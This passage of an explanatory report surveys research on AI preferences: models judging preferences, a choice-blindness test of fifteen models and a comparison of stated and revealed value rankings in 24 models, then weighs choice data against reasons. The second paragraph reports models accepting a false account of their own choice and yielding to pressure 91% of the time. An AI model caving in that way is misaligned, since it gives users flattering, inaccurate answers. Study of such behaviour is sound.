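Some developers have models supply the preferences in place of people. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds large inconsistencies in such judgments, which depend on the form of the question and on the model. People are inconsistent too, so for a fair comparison researchers would have to ask the model and the people it replaces the same questions.

Wu tested fifteen models for choice blindness. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. The experimenter then calmly referred to the other answer as the model's choice. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Four models made the error significantly more often when their first reply contained no explanation, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. That model had apparently been checking the claim against its own earlier text. When the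 experimenter described the choice correctly but explicitly pressed the model to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### Models' own stated and revealed preferences

Researchers also compare models' stated values with their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences are its decisions in concrete scenarios.

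Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. For the stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values mattered more. For the revealed ranking, the model chose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, and each choice counted as a win for some values over others. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The answer depended heavily on whether a model could reply "equal preference" or "depends":

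| When the model could decline to choose | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely, and about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only when stating its values | Much higher, and about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could decline to state a preference, they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues left these replies out of the rankings, which helped at first because the remaining answers reflected firmer preferences. But when models could also decline in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and their revealed rankings rested on the few remaining choices. The low agreement is therefore weak evidence that the models act against their stated values, and better evidence that many of them have no firm ranking or at least avoid giving one. Forcing them to choose would have produced a complete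 ranking anyway, as with Ana's forced choice between the train and the plane.

The dilemmas are also only descriptions, so a model's "revealed" preference here is what it says it would do. Mahajan and colleagues tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking by including that ranking in its instructions. A few models became more consistent, but many became less so, including the Claude models.

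### The case for relying on choices

Edelman defends choice data well, although he wants to replace it. Choices show the priorities people act on in almost every part of life. People can make choices without being eloquent or introspective, and those choices leave purchase histories and voting records that others can check. Edelman concedes that information about values is much harder to verify.

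Collecting reasons has considerable drawbacks. In the Dutch consultation, 500 of the 1,376 participants wrote none, so a method that relied on reasons would ignore more than a third of the participants and favour people who like writing. The chatbot interviews took a typical participant 15 minutes, whereas a train company records Ana's ticket without asking her anything.

Reasons are also easier to fake than choices. Ana has to give up two hours to take the train, but she can say that she cares about emissions without giving up anything. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that people find it hard to describe in detail what a value makes them look for unless they have lived by it. That argument is weaker now that anyone can have a language model write a convincing description in seconds, though they intended it only for well-meaning participants.

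Choices can be manipulated in a different way. A company can change what people choose without changing what they want, for example by making its product necessary for getting to work. Even a choice that is hard to fake can be hard to interpret, as Ana's two tickets are. An observer can reasonably rely on choices for routine predictions and ask for reasons only when competing explanations lead to different predictions about what someone will do next. A booking assistant could ask Ana for her reasons once, when the first clean flight goes on sale, and then see whether she books it.
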